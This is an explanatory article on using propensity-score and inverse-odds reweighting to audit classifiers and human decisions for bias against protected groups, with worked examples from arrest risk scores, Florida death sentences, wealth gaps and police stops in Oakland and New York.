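# Propensity-score reweighting as a reference for auditing classifiers for group bias

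## Why is a raw gap between groups not enough to show bias?

Propensity-score reweighting is a statistical method that makes two groups of people comparable by giving extra weight to members of one group whose recorded attributes resemble those of the other, until the groups match on those attributes. Researchers use it to estimate the effect of a treatment that was not randomly assigned. They also use it to audit classifiers, the models that sort people by predicted risk or merit. In an audit, the reweighted group's results estimate what the other group's results would be if group membership made no difference. The main recent method of this kind is Conditional Bias Scan, described in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023; revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026).

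A classifier usually first produces a score, P, between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a person is to have some outcome, such as a later arrest or a missed loan payment. A threshold then turns the score into a yes/no recommendation, $P_{bin}$, which flags everyone who scores above it. The outcome, Y, comes later and equals 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it didn't. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes this arrangement for FICO scores, which American lenders use to predict default, and points out that moving the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms.

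An auditor wants to know whether such a system is biased against a protected group, one that people have historically singled out for unjustified mistreatment. Protected categories under United States law include race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth. Members of the protected group have A=1, and everyone else, the non-protected group, has A=0. The other recorded attributes, such as age or prior record, are the covariates, X. The auditor needs the group labels even if the classifier was not given them. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) explains that when labels are missing for some people, an auditor can no longer say whom the system harmed.

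A classifier without access to A can still be biased. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, shows that many attributes, each only slightly correlated with group membership, can together predict it with high accuracy. Removing A from the inputs therefore does little to rule out bias, and the auditor has to look at the classifier's results.

### Three fairness criteria

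The simplest thing to look at is how often the classifier flags each group. *Demographic parity* holds when the two rates are equal:

$$\Pr(P_{bin}=1 \mid A=1) = \Pr(P_{bin}=1 \mid A=0)$$

A shorter way to write this is $P_{bin} \perp A$, where ⊥ means that knowing one quantity doesn't help you predict the other. The raw gap is the protected group's rate minus the other group's rate, so demographic parity means a raw gap of zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes comparing favorable-decision rates as the primary focus of traditional audits, and adds that a model can equalize those rates while relying on different proxy variables for different groups.

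Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity, which requires a lender to accept the same percentage of applicants from each group. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other. And if the groups default at different rates, the criterion rules out even a perfect predictor, one that flags exactly the people who will default.

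Both complaints concern the outcome, which demographic parity ignores. Two other criteria bring it in:

- *Separation* requires the same predictions for people with the same outcome: $P \perp A \mid Y$, where the vertical bar restricts the comparison to people who share a value of Y. For a yes/no recommendation, this means that both groups have the same true positive rate (the share of people with Y=1 whom the classifier flags) and the same false positive rate (the share of people with Y=0 whom it flags).
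- *Sufficiency* requires the same outcomes for people with the same prediction: $Y \perp A \mid P$. If 35% of protected people with a certain score go on to have the outcome, then 35% of the others with that score must do so too.

These criteria conflict when the groups have different base rates, that is, different shares of people with Y=1. Suppose half of one group and a quarter of the other have the outcome, and a classifier flags 60% of people with the outcome and 20% of those without it in both groups, so separation holds. The classifier then flags 40% of the first group and 30% of the second, so demographic parity fails. Its flags are right 75% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, so sufficiency fails too. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a general version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered calibrated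 scores, whose values match the actual outcome rates in each group. Such a score can have equal average values across groups, both for people with the outcome and for people without it, only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

So an auditor has to choose a criterion. But every criterion has a further problem, which is easiest to see with demographic parity.

### What the raw gap mixes together

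Suppose a classifier flags people as at high risk of a later arrest, and the only covariate is whether a person has a prior record. The numbers are invented.

| | Protected group | Non-protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Prior record | 168 of 300 flagged (56%) | 100 of 200 flagged (50%) |
| No prior record | 12 of 100 flagged (12%) | 40 of 400 flagged (10%) |
| Everyone | 180 of 400 flagged (45%) | 140 of 600 flagged (23.3%) |

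The classifier gives protected people unfavorable results about twice as often as other people, a raw gap of 21.7 percentage points. The gap is 6 points among people with a record and 2 points among people without one. Any weighted average of those two gaps lies between 2 and 6 points, so most of the raw gap must come from a difference in the share of each group that has a record.

The rest of the gap comes from the make-up of the groups. Three quarters of the protected group have a record, compared with one third of the other group, and the classifier flags people with a record far more often in both groups. The protected group would therefore have a higher overall flag rate even if the classifier flagged people with the same record status at the same rate in both groups. *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Žliobaitė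 and Calders, 2013) makes the same point about hiring. If most male applicants are highly educated and few female applicants are, education could explain a difference in acceptance rates, so the difference doesn't necessarily reflect sex discrimination.

Suppose the classifier's operator closed the whole 21.7-point gap by flagging fewer protected people. If the operator flagged 10% of protected people without a record, the same rate as in the other group, it would have to flag only about 28% of protected people with a record, compared with 50% of other people with a record. Kamiran and colleagues call this reverse discrimination, and they found that methods built to remove the whole gap tend to produce it.

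A classifier can also treat similar people differently without producing a raw gap. If every percentage in the first two rows of the table stayed the same but only about 26% of protected people had a record, both groups would have an overall rate of 23.3%. The raw gap would be zero and demographic parity would hold, but the classifier would still flag protected people more often than others with the same record. A raw gap is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a difference in how the classifier treats similar people.

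All of this assumes that it is legitimate to hold prior record equal. Someone might dispute that, for example if the police had arrested the two groups at different rates for the same conduct. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) notes that the analyst has to justify the choice of conditioning variables from outside the mathematics.

### The null expectation

To pull the two parts of the gap apart, the auditor needs a number that the table doesn't show directly: the rate at which the classifier would flag the protected group if people with the same covariates had the same results in both groups. This is the *null expectation*. It keeps the protected group's make-up and borrows the non-protected group's results. In the example, 75% of protected people have a record and 25% do not, so the calculation is

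$$0.75 \times 50\% + 0.25 \times 10\% = 40\%$$

or 160 people out of 400. The classifier in fact flagged 180. In general, for a quantity I that the auditor compares between the groups,

$$\text{null expectation} = \sum_x \Pr(X=x \mid A=1)\; \mathbb{E}[I \mid X=x, A=0]$$

where the sum runs over all values of the covariates and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average.

The 40% sits between the two observed rates and splits the raw gap. The distance from 23.3% to 40%, or 16.7 points, is what the difference in make-up would produce by itself. The distance from 40% to 45% is the adjusted gap, 5 points, and comes from different results for people with the same record. (It is the average of the 6-point and 2-point gaps, with three quarters of the weight on the first.)

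The explained part of a gap can be calculated from different reference rates. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, gives a formula that allows any "desired acceptance rate" at each level of the explanatory attribute. Kamiran and colleagues' version, as *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) presents it, uses the plain average of the two groups' rates. In the example, those averages are 53% for people with a record and 11% for people without, so 17.5 points are explained and 4.2 unexplained. These figures differ little from 16.7 and 5, but the average reflects how the classifier treated the protected group. Rates from the non-protected group alone avoid this, which makes them the natural choice for estimating how protected people would fare if the classifier treated them like everyone else.

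### The null hypothesis

The null expectation follows from a hypothesis about the population, and the hypothesis covers far more than flagging rates. Boxer and colleagues state it in their 2023 text as

$$H_0: \; I \perp A \mid (C, X)$$

Here I is the *event variable*, the quantity that the auditor compares between groups, and C is the *conditioning variable*, whatever the chosen fairness criterion holds fixed besides the covariates. The criterion is met when, among people with the same covariates and the same value of C, I has the same distribution in every group. The auditor gets different criteria by choosing different quantities for I and C.

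| Version | Event variable I | Conditioning variable C | Comparison, among people with the same covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation, predictions | Score P | Outcome Y | Average score of people with the same outcome |
| Separation, recommendations | Recommendation $P_{bin}$ | Outcome Y | Flagging rate of people with the same outcome |
| Sufficiency, predictions | Outcome Y | Score P | Outcome rate of people with the same score |
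| Sufficiency, recommendations | Outcome Y | Recommendation $P_{bin}$ | Outcome rate of people with the same recommendation |

An auditor can also fix C at a single value. For example, an auditor worried about false alarms would compare flagging rates only among people with Y=0. The abstract of the 2026 version likewise presents separation and sufficiency as conditional independence statements.

The running example is simpler than any of the four. Its event variable is the flag, its covariate is the prior record, and it has no conditioning variable because the table contains no outcomes. The hypothesis reduces to $P_{bin} \perp A \mid X$, which is demographic parity among people with the same record. This is often called conditional demographic parity.

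Separation compares people with the same outcome C, but the hypothesis also includes the covariates X because people with the same outcome can still differ in those. For example, among people with no later arrest, the classifier flags those with a prior record more often. If they form a larger share of the protected group, that group will have a higher false positive rate even if the classifier flags people with the same record and outcome at the same rate in both groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that predictors that are as accurate as the data allow don't generally perform equally well across groups, because the groups' data differ. If the same covariates imply the same chance of the outcome in every group, and the model sees only those covariates, the differences in performance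 vanish once the evaluator holds the covariates fixed.

The unadjusted comparison is still useful because it shows how heavily the system's decisions fall on each group, whatever the cause of any difference. Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, recommend that auditors run an unconditional test of independence alongside a conditional one.

If the null hypothesis is true, the protected group's actual rate should match the null expectation, apart from chance. But the rates can also match when the null hypothesis is false. Suppose the classifier had flagged 135 of the 300 protected people with a record and 25 of the 100 without. The total is 160, exactly the expected number, so the adjusted gap is zero. Yet the classifier would be flagging protected people with a record less often than their counterparts (45% against 50%) and those without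 a record more often (25% against 10%). Boxer and colleagues therefore compute an expectation, $\hat{I}_i$, for every protected person. In the example, it is 0.50 for each person with a record and 0.10 for each person without. They then search for subgroups whose actual results differ from these expectations.

The auditor has to estimate these expectations from data on non-protected people who resemble the protected person, because the auditor can observe what the classifier did for that person but not what it would have done for a non-protected person with the same attributes. With one yes/no covariate, the auditor can read the estimate directly from the table. With ten, there are 1,024 possible combinations, more than the 1,000 people in the example, so many cells would be empty or nearly empty, and the auditor uses weights instead.

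## How do the weights turn one group into a reference for another?

With many covariates, the auditor gives each non-protected person a weight that depends on a single number, the *propensity score*. This is the probability that a person with covariates x belongs to the protected group:

$$e(x) = \Pr(A=1 \mid X=x)$$

The term "propensity score" comes from *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983), which defines it as the probability of receiving a treatment, given what the researcher has recorded about a person. Nobody assigns people to a race or a sex, so in an audit the score is the share of people with the same recorded attributes who belong to the protected group. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2016) explicitly allows this use and gives comparisons between races as an example.

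In the arrest example, 300 of the 500 people with a prior record are in the protected group, so their propensity score is 0.6. Of the 500 people without a record, 100 are in the protected group, so their score is 0.2. The propensity score is separate from the classifier's score P. Its calculation doesn't use flags or outcomes, so an auditor can set the weights before looking at any results.

### From the score to the weight

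The auditor wants a weight w(x) that gives the non-protected group the protected group's make-up:

$$p(x \mid A=1) = w(x)\; p(x \mid A=0)$$

The weight therefore must equal the ratio of the two shares. People with a record make up 75% of the protected group and 33.3% of the other group, a ratio of 2.25. For people without a record, the shares are 25% and 66.7%, a ratio of 0.375.

With ten covariates, most combinations are too rare for the auditor to estimate these shares directly. Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, get around this with Bayes' rule, which expresses each share in terms of the propensity score:

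$$p(x \mid A=1) = \frac{e(x)\,p(x)}{\Pr(A=1)}, \qquad p(x \mid A=0) = \frac{(1-e(x))\,p(x)}{\Pr(A=0)}$$

Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{p(x \mid A=1)}{p(x \mid A=0)} = \frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)} \times \frac{\Pr(A=0)}{\Pr(A=1)}$$

The term p(x), which measures how common each combination of attributes is, cancels. The auditor only needs to know how people with a given combination divide between the two groups. This is much easier to model because it means predicting a yes/no label from the covariates.

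The last factor is 600/400, or 1.5, in the example. It is the same for everyone, so it has no effect on an average. The weighted mean is

$$\text{null expectation} \approx \frac{\sum_{i:\,A_i=0} w_i\, I_i}{\sum_{i:\,A_i=0} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e(x_i)}{1-e(x_i)}$$

and multiplying every weight by 1.5 would multiply the top and the bottom by 1.5 too. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether the auditor's data contain the two groups in their true proportions. If the auditor had collected 800 protected people with the same make-up instead of 400, the propensity scores would be 0.75 and 0.33, and both weights would double. The null expectation would stay where it was.

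Each non-protected person gets a weight of e/(1−e), the odds that a person with the same covariates is protected. A non-protected person with a propensity score of 0.5 counts as one person, one with 0.9 counts as nine, and one with 0.1 counts as a ninth of a person. Protected people all keep a weight of 1.

### The example, reweighted

These are the 600 non-protected people, with their weights:

| | People | Propensity score | Weight | Weighted people | Weighted flags |
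|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior record | 200 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 300 | 150 |
| No prior record | 400 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 100 | 10 |
| Everyone | 600 | | | 400 | 160 |

The reweighted group now counts as 300 people with a record and 100 without, which matches the protected group's make-up. The weights leave the flag rates at 50% for people with a record and 10% for those without, and change only how much each rate contributes to the total. The weighted rate is 160 out of 400, or 40%, so the adjusted gap is still 5 points.

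Applying the non-protected group's two rates to the protected group's make-up also gave 40%, and it always will when the auditor calculates the propensity scores from counts like these. The odds are then a ratio of counts:

$$\frac{e}{1-e} = \frac{300/500}{200/500} = \frac{300}{200} = 1.5$$

If each of the 200 non-protected people with a record has a weight of 300/200, together they count as 300 people, which is the number of protected people with a record. *Direct standardisation* applies one group's rates to another group's make-up. When there are only a few categories and each includes people from both groups, weighting is the same calculation in a different order.

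The methods differ when there are many categories. Rosenbaum and Rubin showed that scores calculated from counts balance the sample exactly wherever both groups are present. They also noted that unless the covariates take only a few values, most combinations will contain people from just one group, and the score there will be 0 or 1. The auditor then has to estimate the scores with a model, often a logistic regression, and how well the groups match depends on how good that model is.

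### Why one score can stand in for many covariates

Matching the groups on one covariate at a time doesn't work. Ridgeway (2025) demonstrates this in the course notes *L9 Boosted propensity score estimation*, using simulated data on 100 treated and 100 untreated people. The outcome depended on two yes/no covariates and their combination, and the treatment had no effect. But the average outcome was 5.0 for the untreated people and 0.9 for the treated people, because their covariates differed. When Ridgeway weighted the untreated people to match the treated people on the first covariate alone, the second remained far out of balance.

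Ridgeway calculated a weight for each of the four combinations. One combination contained 48 treated and 3 untreated people, so each of the 3 received a weight of 16. Another contained 5 treated and 79 untreated people, so each of the 79 received a weight of 0.06. The untreated group's weighted average was 0.83, close enough to the treated group's 0.90 that chance could explain the difference. An ordinary regression that included both covariates, but not their interaction, gave a statistically significant but incorrect effect of −0.79.

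More covariates produce many more combinations, but different combinations can share a weight. Take two kinds of people:

| | Protected | Non-protected | Propensity score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 40 | 60 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Second kind | 80 | 120 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

The first kind makes up a third of the protected people here and a third of the non-protected people. The groups already match, so the auditor doesn't need to distinguish the two kinds when weighting.

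Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that this holds for any number of covariates:

$$X \perp A \mid e(X)$$

Among people with the same propensity score, the covariates have the same distribution in both groups, because the score already contains everything the covariates reveal about group membership. Once you know that a person's score is 0.4, learning that they are 19 years old and have two prior arrests doesn't help you guess their group. Learning their group therefore doesn't help you guess their age or number of prior arrests.

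They also proved that any summary that lumps together people with different propensity scores will leave the groups unmatched on some characteristic. In the arrest example, lumping together people with scores of 0.6 and 0.2 brings back the original mismatch in prior records.

Correct weights match the groups on combinations of covariates as well as on each covariate separately. They therefore work within a subgroup defined by covariates, such as women under 25, if the auditor divides by the total weight in that subgroup.

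People with the same propensity score can be very different. In the table above, the first kind might be teenagers with no record, whom the classifier rarely flags, and the second kind might be older people with long records, whom it usually flags. The weighted average is still right for the group, because both kinds appear in the right proportions, but it would be a poor expectation for any one of the teenagers. Conditional Bias Scan needs an expectation for each protected person, so Boxer et al. (2023) use the odds weights to fit an outcome model that also includes the person's covariates.

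### Several names for the same weight

Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011), in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, call this method "weighting by the odds". The weight is also called an *inverse-odds weight*, because the odds of being protected equal one divided by the odds of being non-protected. A person with a record has odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or about 0.67, of being non-protected, so their weight is one divided by 0.67, or 1.5.

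Li and colleagues list the weights under the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), the average effect of a condition on those who have it, so researchers also call them ATT weights. *Methods for Indirect Treatment Comparison*, a review of methods for comparing medical treatments, uses a fourth name, standardised-mortality-ratio weights. A standardised mortality ratio is the number of deaths in a group divided by the number expected if another population's death rates applied to it. In the arrest example, the equivalent ratio is 180 actual flags divided by 160 expected flags, or 1.125.

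Ordinary *inverse-probability weights* instead weight each person by one over the probability of being in their own group, which is 1/e for protected people and 1/(1−e) for everyone else. This gives both groups the make-up of the combined population (*Arbitrated Indirect Treatment Comparisons*, 2025).

Li and colleagues fit both kinds of weight into one scheme. The analyst first chooses a target population by choosing a function h(x), which determines how much people with covariates x should count. The weights are then h(x)/e(x) for one group and h(x)/(1−e(x)) for the other. Setting h(x)=1 gives inverse-probability weights. Setting h(x)=e(x) gives weights of 1 and e/(1−e), the ones for this kind of audit. A third choice, h(x)=1−e(x), gives the protected group the other group's make-up. Each choice leads to a different gap in the arrest example:

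| Target make-up | Weight if protected | Weight if non-protected | Share with a record | Protected rate | Non-protected rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 1 | e/(1−e) | 75% | 45% | 40% | 5 points |
| Everyone | 1/e | 1/(1−e) | 50% | 34% | 30% | 4 points |
| Non-protected group | (1−e)/e | 1 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 3.3 points |

All three are averages of the same 6-point and 2-point gaps and differ only in the share of people with a record in the target. An auditor who wants to know how the classifier treats the protected group as it actually is should use the first row. The 34% in the second row is the flag rate the protected group would have if only half its members had a record, and no actual group has this rate.

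To tell which weights a researcher used, it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name. The medical study *Improved survival of non-small cell lung cancer patients after introducing patient navigation* uses the term "inverse probability of treatment weight", but its formula gives treated patients a weight of 1 and the others e/(1−e).

### How much information the weighted group contains

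The 600 non-protected people have a total weight of 400, but neither number measures how precise their weighted average is. Some people count six times as much as others, so the average depends heavily on a minority of the sample. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

Ridgeway derives this formula by assuming that the event varies equally for everyone, whatever their weight. In the example,

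$$\text{ESS} = \frac{400^2}{200 \times 1.5^2 + 400 \times 0.25^2} = \frac{160{,}000}{475} \approx 337$$

The 600 people therefore provide about as much information as 337 equally weighted people would. The standard error of the 40% expectation, its typical error from chance, is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 if all 600 people counted equally. Li and colleagues give a related formula for the precision of the gap itself. By that formula, weighting increases the variance of the gap by about 31% here.

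The loss is worse when the groups differ more. Ridgeway also applies the weights to real data on 326 people convicted of murder in Florida in 1976 and 1977. The event is a death sentence, black defendants are the protected group, and the only covariate is the victim's race. The courts sentenced 10.2% of the black defendants to death and 11.9% of the white defendants, so the raw gap is −1.6 points, which seems to favor black defendants.

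But courts imposed the death penalty far more often when the victim was white, and the defendants' victims differed greatly:

| | Black defendants sentenced to death | White defendants sentenced to death | Weight for each white defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black victim | 6 of 103 (5.8%) | 0 of 9 (0%) | 11.4 |
| White victim | 11 of 63 (17.5%) | 19 of 151 (12.6%) | 0.42 |

After weighting, the white defendants' death penalty rate falls from 11.9% to 4.8%. The adjusted gap is 5.5 points in the other direction, with black defendants receiving the death penalty about twice as often as the weighted white defendants. Ridgeway warns that factors missing from the data, such as the victim's age or the relationship between victim and killer, could change the result again.

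The weights are also a reason for caution, because nine white defendants with black victims carry 62% of the total weight, and the effective sample size of the 160 white defendants is 23. Ridgeway's 95% confidence interval for the adjusted gap runs from 0 to 10.9 points. This is probably too narrow, because zero death sentences among nine people is weak evidence that the true rate is close to zero. If the courts had sentenced one of those nine to death, the null expectation would have been 11.7% instead of 4.8%, and the adjusted gap would have been −1.4 points, almost the same as the raw gap.

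## Where did this kind of comparison come from, and what did early audits find?

In 1973, ten years before Rosenbaum and Rubin defined the propensity score, the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a method for splitting wage gaps this way. Economists now call it the *Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition*. Oaxaca applied it to men and women in urban labor markets.

The method uses regression instead of weights. The analyst fits a linear equation to the non-protected group that predicts wages from covariates such as schooling and experience, then puts the protected group's average covariates into that equation. The result is a null expectation: what protected workers would earn on average if their attributes brought them the same pay as other workers. The raw gap then splits in two:

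$$\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0 = \underbrace{(\bar{X}_1 - \bar{X}_0)\,\beta_0}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{\bar{X}_1\,(\beta_1 - \beta_0)}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average wage, $\bar{X}$ its average covariates (including a constant), and β the coefficients of its regression. The subscript 1 marks the protected group. The unexplained part is the adjusted gap.

In the arrest example, the regression for non-protected people gives a flag rate of 10% for those without a prior record and adds 40 points for those with one. Since 75% of protected people have a record, their expected flag rate is 10% + 0.75 × 40 points, or 40%, the same as with the weights.

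### From averages to whole distributions

A regression of this kind yields only an average. In *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996) studied why American wages became more unequal between 1979 and 1988. Inequality depends on the whole distribution of wages, so they reweighted the workers instead.

Their two groups were workers in different years. To see what 1988 wages would have looked like if workers' attributes z had stayed as they were in 1979, the analyst weights each 1988 worker by how much more common those attributes were in 1979. In the notation of course notes from MIT, slightly simplified, the resulting distribution of wages w is

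$$f^*(w) = \int f_{1988}(w \mid z)\;\psi(z)\;dF_{1988}(z), \qquad \psi(z) = \frac{dF_{1979}(z)}{dF_{1988}(z)}$$

The weight ψ is the same ratio of shares that leads to the inverse-odds weight. Using the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, DiNardo and colleagues found that the decline of unions and the falling real value of the minimum wage accounted for a significant share of the rise in inequality. The minimum wage mattered most for women, and the decline of unions mattered most for men.

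Each reweighted person keeps their own result, so the analyst can calculate a median or the share of people above any cutoff, as well as an average. For a classifier, one set of weights is therefore enough to compare the groups at every threshold.

Economists later used the same weights to study gaps between groups of people, though they did not always reweight the group that an audit would. *Decomposition of gender wage inequalities through calibration*, an article on Swiss earnings, describes reweighting women to match men's characteristics, whereas an audit would reweight the men.

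### When a straight line misleads

The direction matters most when the groups barely overlap. In the 2001 working paper *Accounting for the Black-White Wealth Gap*, which became a journal article in 2002, Barsky, Bound and colleagues asked how much of the difference in wealth between black and white Americans comes from differences in earnings, their only covariate. They saw two problems with using Oaxaca-Blinder here. Wealth doesn't rise linearly with earnings, and black households' earnings were so much lower that the regression would have to predict wealth at earnings levels where it had little or no data.

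An example with invented numbers shows the first problem. Suppose a third of white households are at each of three earnings levels, while black households are only at the lower two:

| Yearly earnings | Share of black households | Average white wealth | Wealth predicted by a straight line | Weight for white households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 75% | $30,000 | −$5,000 | 2.25 |
| $60,000 | 25% | $60,000 | $130,000 | 0.75 |
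| $100,000 | 0% | $300,000 | $265,000 | 0 |

The reweighted white households have an average wealth of $37,500, which is the correct null expectation. The straight line gives $28,750 because the very wealthy households at the top tilt it, lowering its predictions at the bottom. An analyst using the line would attribute $8,750 too much of the gap to earnings.

The table also shows why the comparison only works in one direction. No black household here earns $100,000, so no weights could give black households the white distribution of earnings. Barsky and colleagues concluded that they couldn't use the data to estimate how much wealth black households would have with white households' earnings. They could estimate how much wealth white households would have with black households' earnings, by reweighting the white households, and then compare the two groups. About two-thirds of the average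 gap was due to earnings. The remaining third isn't a measure of discrimination by anyone in particular, since wealth also depends on things like inheritances.

Kline (2011), in *Oaxaca-Blinder as a Reweighting Estimator*, showed that the Oaxaca-Blinder method is itself a form of reweighting. A regression prediction is a weighted sum of the outcomes used to fit it, so the Oaxaca-Blinder expectation is a weighted average of the non-protected group's outcomes. Kline proved that its weights are the best straight-line approximation to the inverse-odds weights. In the wealth example, they are 2.125, 1 and −0.125, while the correct weights are 2.25, 0.75 and 0. The Oaxaca-Blinder weights reproduce black households' average earnings of $30,000 exactly, but they do so by giving the richest white households a negative weight.

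It follows that Oaxaca-Blinder is *doubly robust*, meaning it gives the right answer if either the outcome or the odds of being in the protected group are linear in the covariates. In the wealth example, neither is linear. Even then, Kline points out, errors in the weights cause bias only if they are correlated with the outcome in the reference group.

In the conference version of the article, Kline tested the methods on a case where an experiment had given the answer. The National Supported Work program gave work experience to randomly chosen disadvantaged Americans, so the earnings of the men who weren't chosen show what participants would have earned without it. Kline replaced those men with poor and recently unemployed men from the Current Population Survey and adjusted for demographic covariates and earnings in 1974 and 1975.

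| Estimated effect on 1978 earnings | Survey comparison group | Randomized comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | −$635 | $1,794 |
| Ordinary regression | $1,369 | $1,676 |
| Inverse-odds weights from a logistic model | $1,440 | $1,808 |
| Oaxaca-Blinder | $1,701 | $1,785 |

The raw comparison with the survey group makes the program look harmful, and every adjustment brings the estimate much closer to the experimental result. Oaxaca-Blinder comes closest, even though many of its weights are negative. But the standard errors of the last two estimates in the survey column are over $800, so these results are much better evidence for adjusting than for choosing one method over the other.

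### Traffic stops in Oakland

Police departments began collecting data on the race of stopped drivers in the late 1990s and early 2000s, amid concern about racial profiling. Ridgeway (2006), in *Assessing the Effect of Race Bias in Post-Traffic Stop Outcomes*, used inverse-odds weights to study what happened to drivers after police in Oakland, California, stopped them. The data covered 7,607 stops between June and December 2003 (Ridgeway and Riley, 2004, *Assessing Racial Profiling More Credibly*). Ridgeway's 2005 slides on the study compare 3,703 black drivers with 3,033 others.

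The two groups' stops were quite different. Police had more often stopped black drivers in East Oakland, late at night, and for mechanical or registration problems. The weights removed nearly all of these differences:

| | Black drivers | Other drivers | Other drivers, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped in East Oakland | 31.9% | 14.1% | 32.7% |
| Stopped between midnight and 4 a.m. | 15.8% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
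| Mechanical or registration problem | 25.7% | 16.2% | 25.8% |
| Dangerous moving violation | 22.5% | 37.2% | 22.6% |
| Oakland resident | 75.8% | 63.6% | 75.5% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 46.5% | 38.4% | 48.2% |
| Male | 75.1% | 73.6% | 76.0% |

The cost was an effective sample size of 1,689, a little over half of the 3,033 drivers. With the stops matched, most of the raw gaps shrank:

| | Black drivers | Other drivers | Other drivers, weighted | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
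|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received a citation | 68% | 79% | 70% | −11 points | −2 points |
| Consent search | 2.2% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Stop lasted under 10 minutes | 47% | 66% | 53% | −19 points | −6 points |

The adjusted gaps for citations and consent searches (where the officer asks the driver for permission) are small enough to be due to chance. For citations, the effective sample size implies a standard error of about 1.4 points. The gap in the length of stops is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Ridgeway and Riley note that the comparison of stop lengths also adjusted for what happened during the stop, such as whether officers searched the driver. If some of those searches were biased, the adjustment would hide the extra time they took.

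The citation gap is hard to interpret even if it is real. Ridgeway and Riley's earlier analysis of the same data put it at 4 points instead of 2, and they offered two explanations. Officers may have been slightly more reluctant to cite black drivers, which would be leniency, or they may have stopped some black drivers for reasons too minor to justify a citation, which would be a form of bias against them. Either would produce a negative gap.

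The choice of reference group changed the result for pat searches, in which an officer feels a person's clothing for weapons. Officers pat-searched 2.7% of black drivers and 2.9% of the weighted non-black drivers, which suggests no bias. But when Ridgeway weighted white drivers alone to match the black drivers, the white drivers' rate was 0.4%. The non-black group also included drivers from other minorities, whom officers must have pat-searched far more often than white drivers. An audit that compares one group with everyone else can miss bias against that group if the classifier also mistreats other groups.

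The weights only make stopped drivers comparable with each other, and police chose whom to stop. To examine that choice, Ridgeway and Riley compared stops just before and just after sunset, on the theory that officers can see a driver's race less easily in the dark. Black drivers made up 50% of the stops in daylight and 54% after dark. Profiling would produce a difference in the opposite direction, and this one wasn't statistically significant.

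### A benchmark for each officer in New York

A department-wide average can hide racial bias by a few officers. Ridgeway and MacDonald (2009), in *Doubly Robust Internal Benchmarking and False Discovery Rates for Detecting Racial Bias*, looked for such officers in data on 500,000 pedestrian stops in New York City in 2006.

Early audits of police stops put one officer's stops in place of the protected group and used colleagues' stops, weighted to resemble that officer's, as the reference group. The event measured was whether the person stopped was black or Hispanic. An officer who works in a mostly black neighborhood will stop mostly black people, but so will colleagues who make similar stops. The weighted share of black and Hispanic people among the colleagues' stops is therefore a fairer benchmark than the citywide average.

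Ridgeway and MacDonald combined the weights with a regression model to make the estimate doubly robust. Nearly 3,000 officers regularly made pedestrian stops, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 150 of them even if none differed from their benchmark. Ridgeway and MacDonald therefore controlled the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the officers flagged. They flagged 15 officers who had stopped substantially more black and Hispanic people than the benchmark predicted.

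The method flagged 15 of 3,000 officers, or 0.5%, but the rest were not necessarily unbiased, because the benchmark was other officers' behavior. If every officer in the city had stopped black pedestrians too readily and to the same degree, each would have matched the benchmark and the method would have flagged nobody.

### Comparing each person with 15 neighbors

Qureshi and colleagues brought the weights into data mining, the search for patterns in large databases, to measure discrimination against individuals. They modeled their method on *situation testing*, in which investigators send pairs of people who are alike except for race or sex to apply for the same job or apartment. They were working with historical records and could not send out testers, so they looked for similar people in the data.

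For each person, they found the 15 others with the most similar attributes, leaving out group membership and the decision. To get the *risk difference*, they subtracted the rate of negative decisions among the non-protected neighbors from the rate among the protected neighbors. Because even near neighbors can differ in ways that affect the decision, they also calculated a version that gives each non-protected neighbor an inverse-odds weight.

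Their example is a woman with a negative decision whose neighbors are 7 women, 4 of them with negative decisions, and 8 men, 3 of them with negative decisions. The ordinary risk difference is 4/7 − 3/8, or 0.196. If all the men have a propensity score of 0.5, they each have a weight of 1 and nothing changes. Two other cases show what the weights can do:

| Propensity score of the 5 men with positive decisions | Their weight | Weighted male rate | Weighted risk difference |
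|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3/8 | 0.196 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3/23 | 0.441 |
| 0 | 0 | 3/3 | −0.429 |

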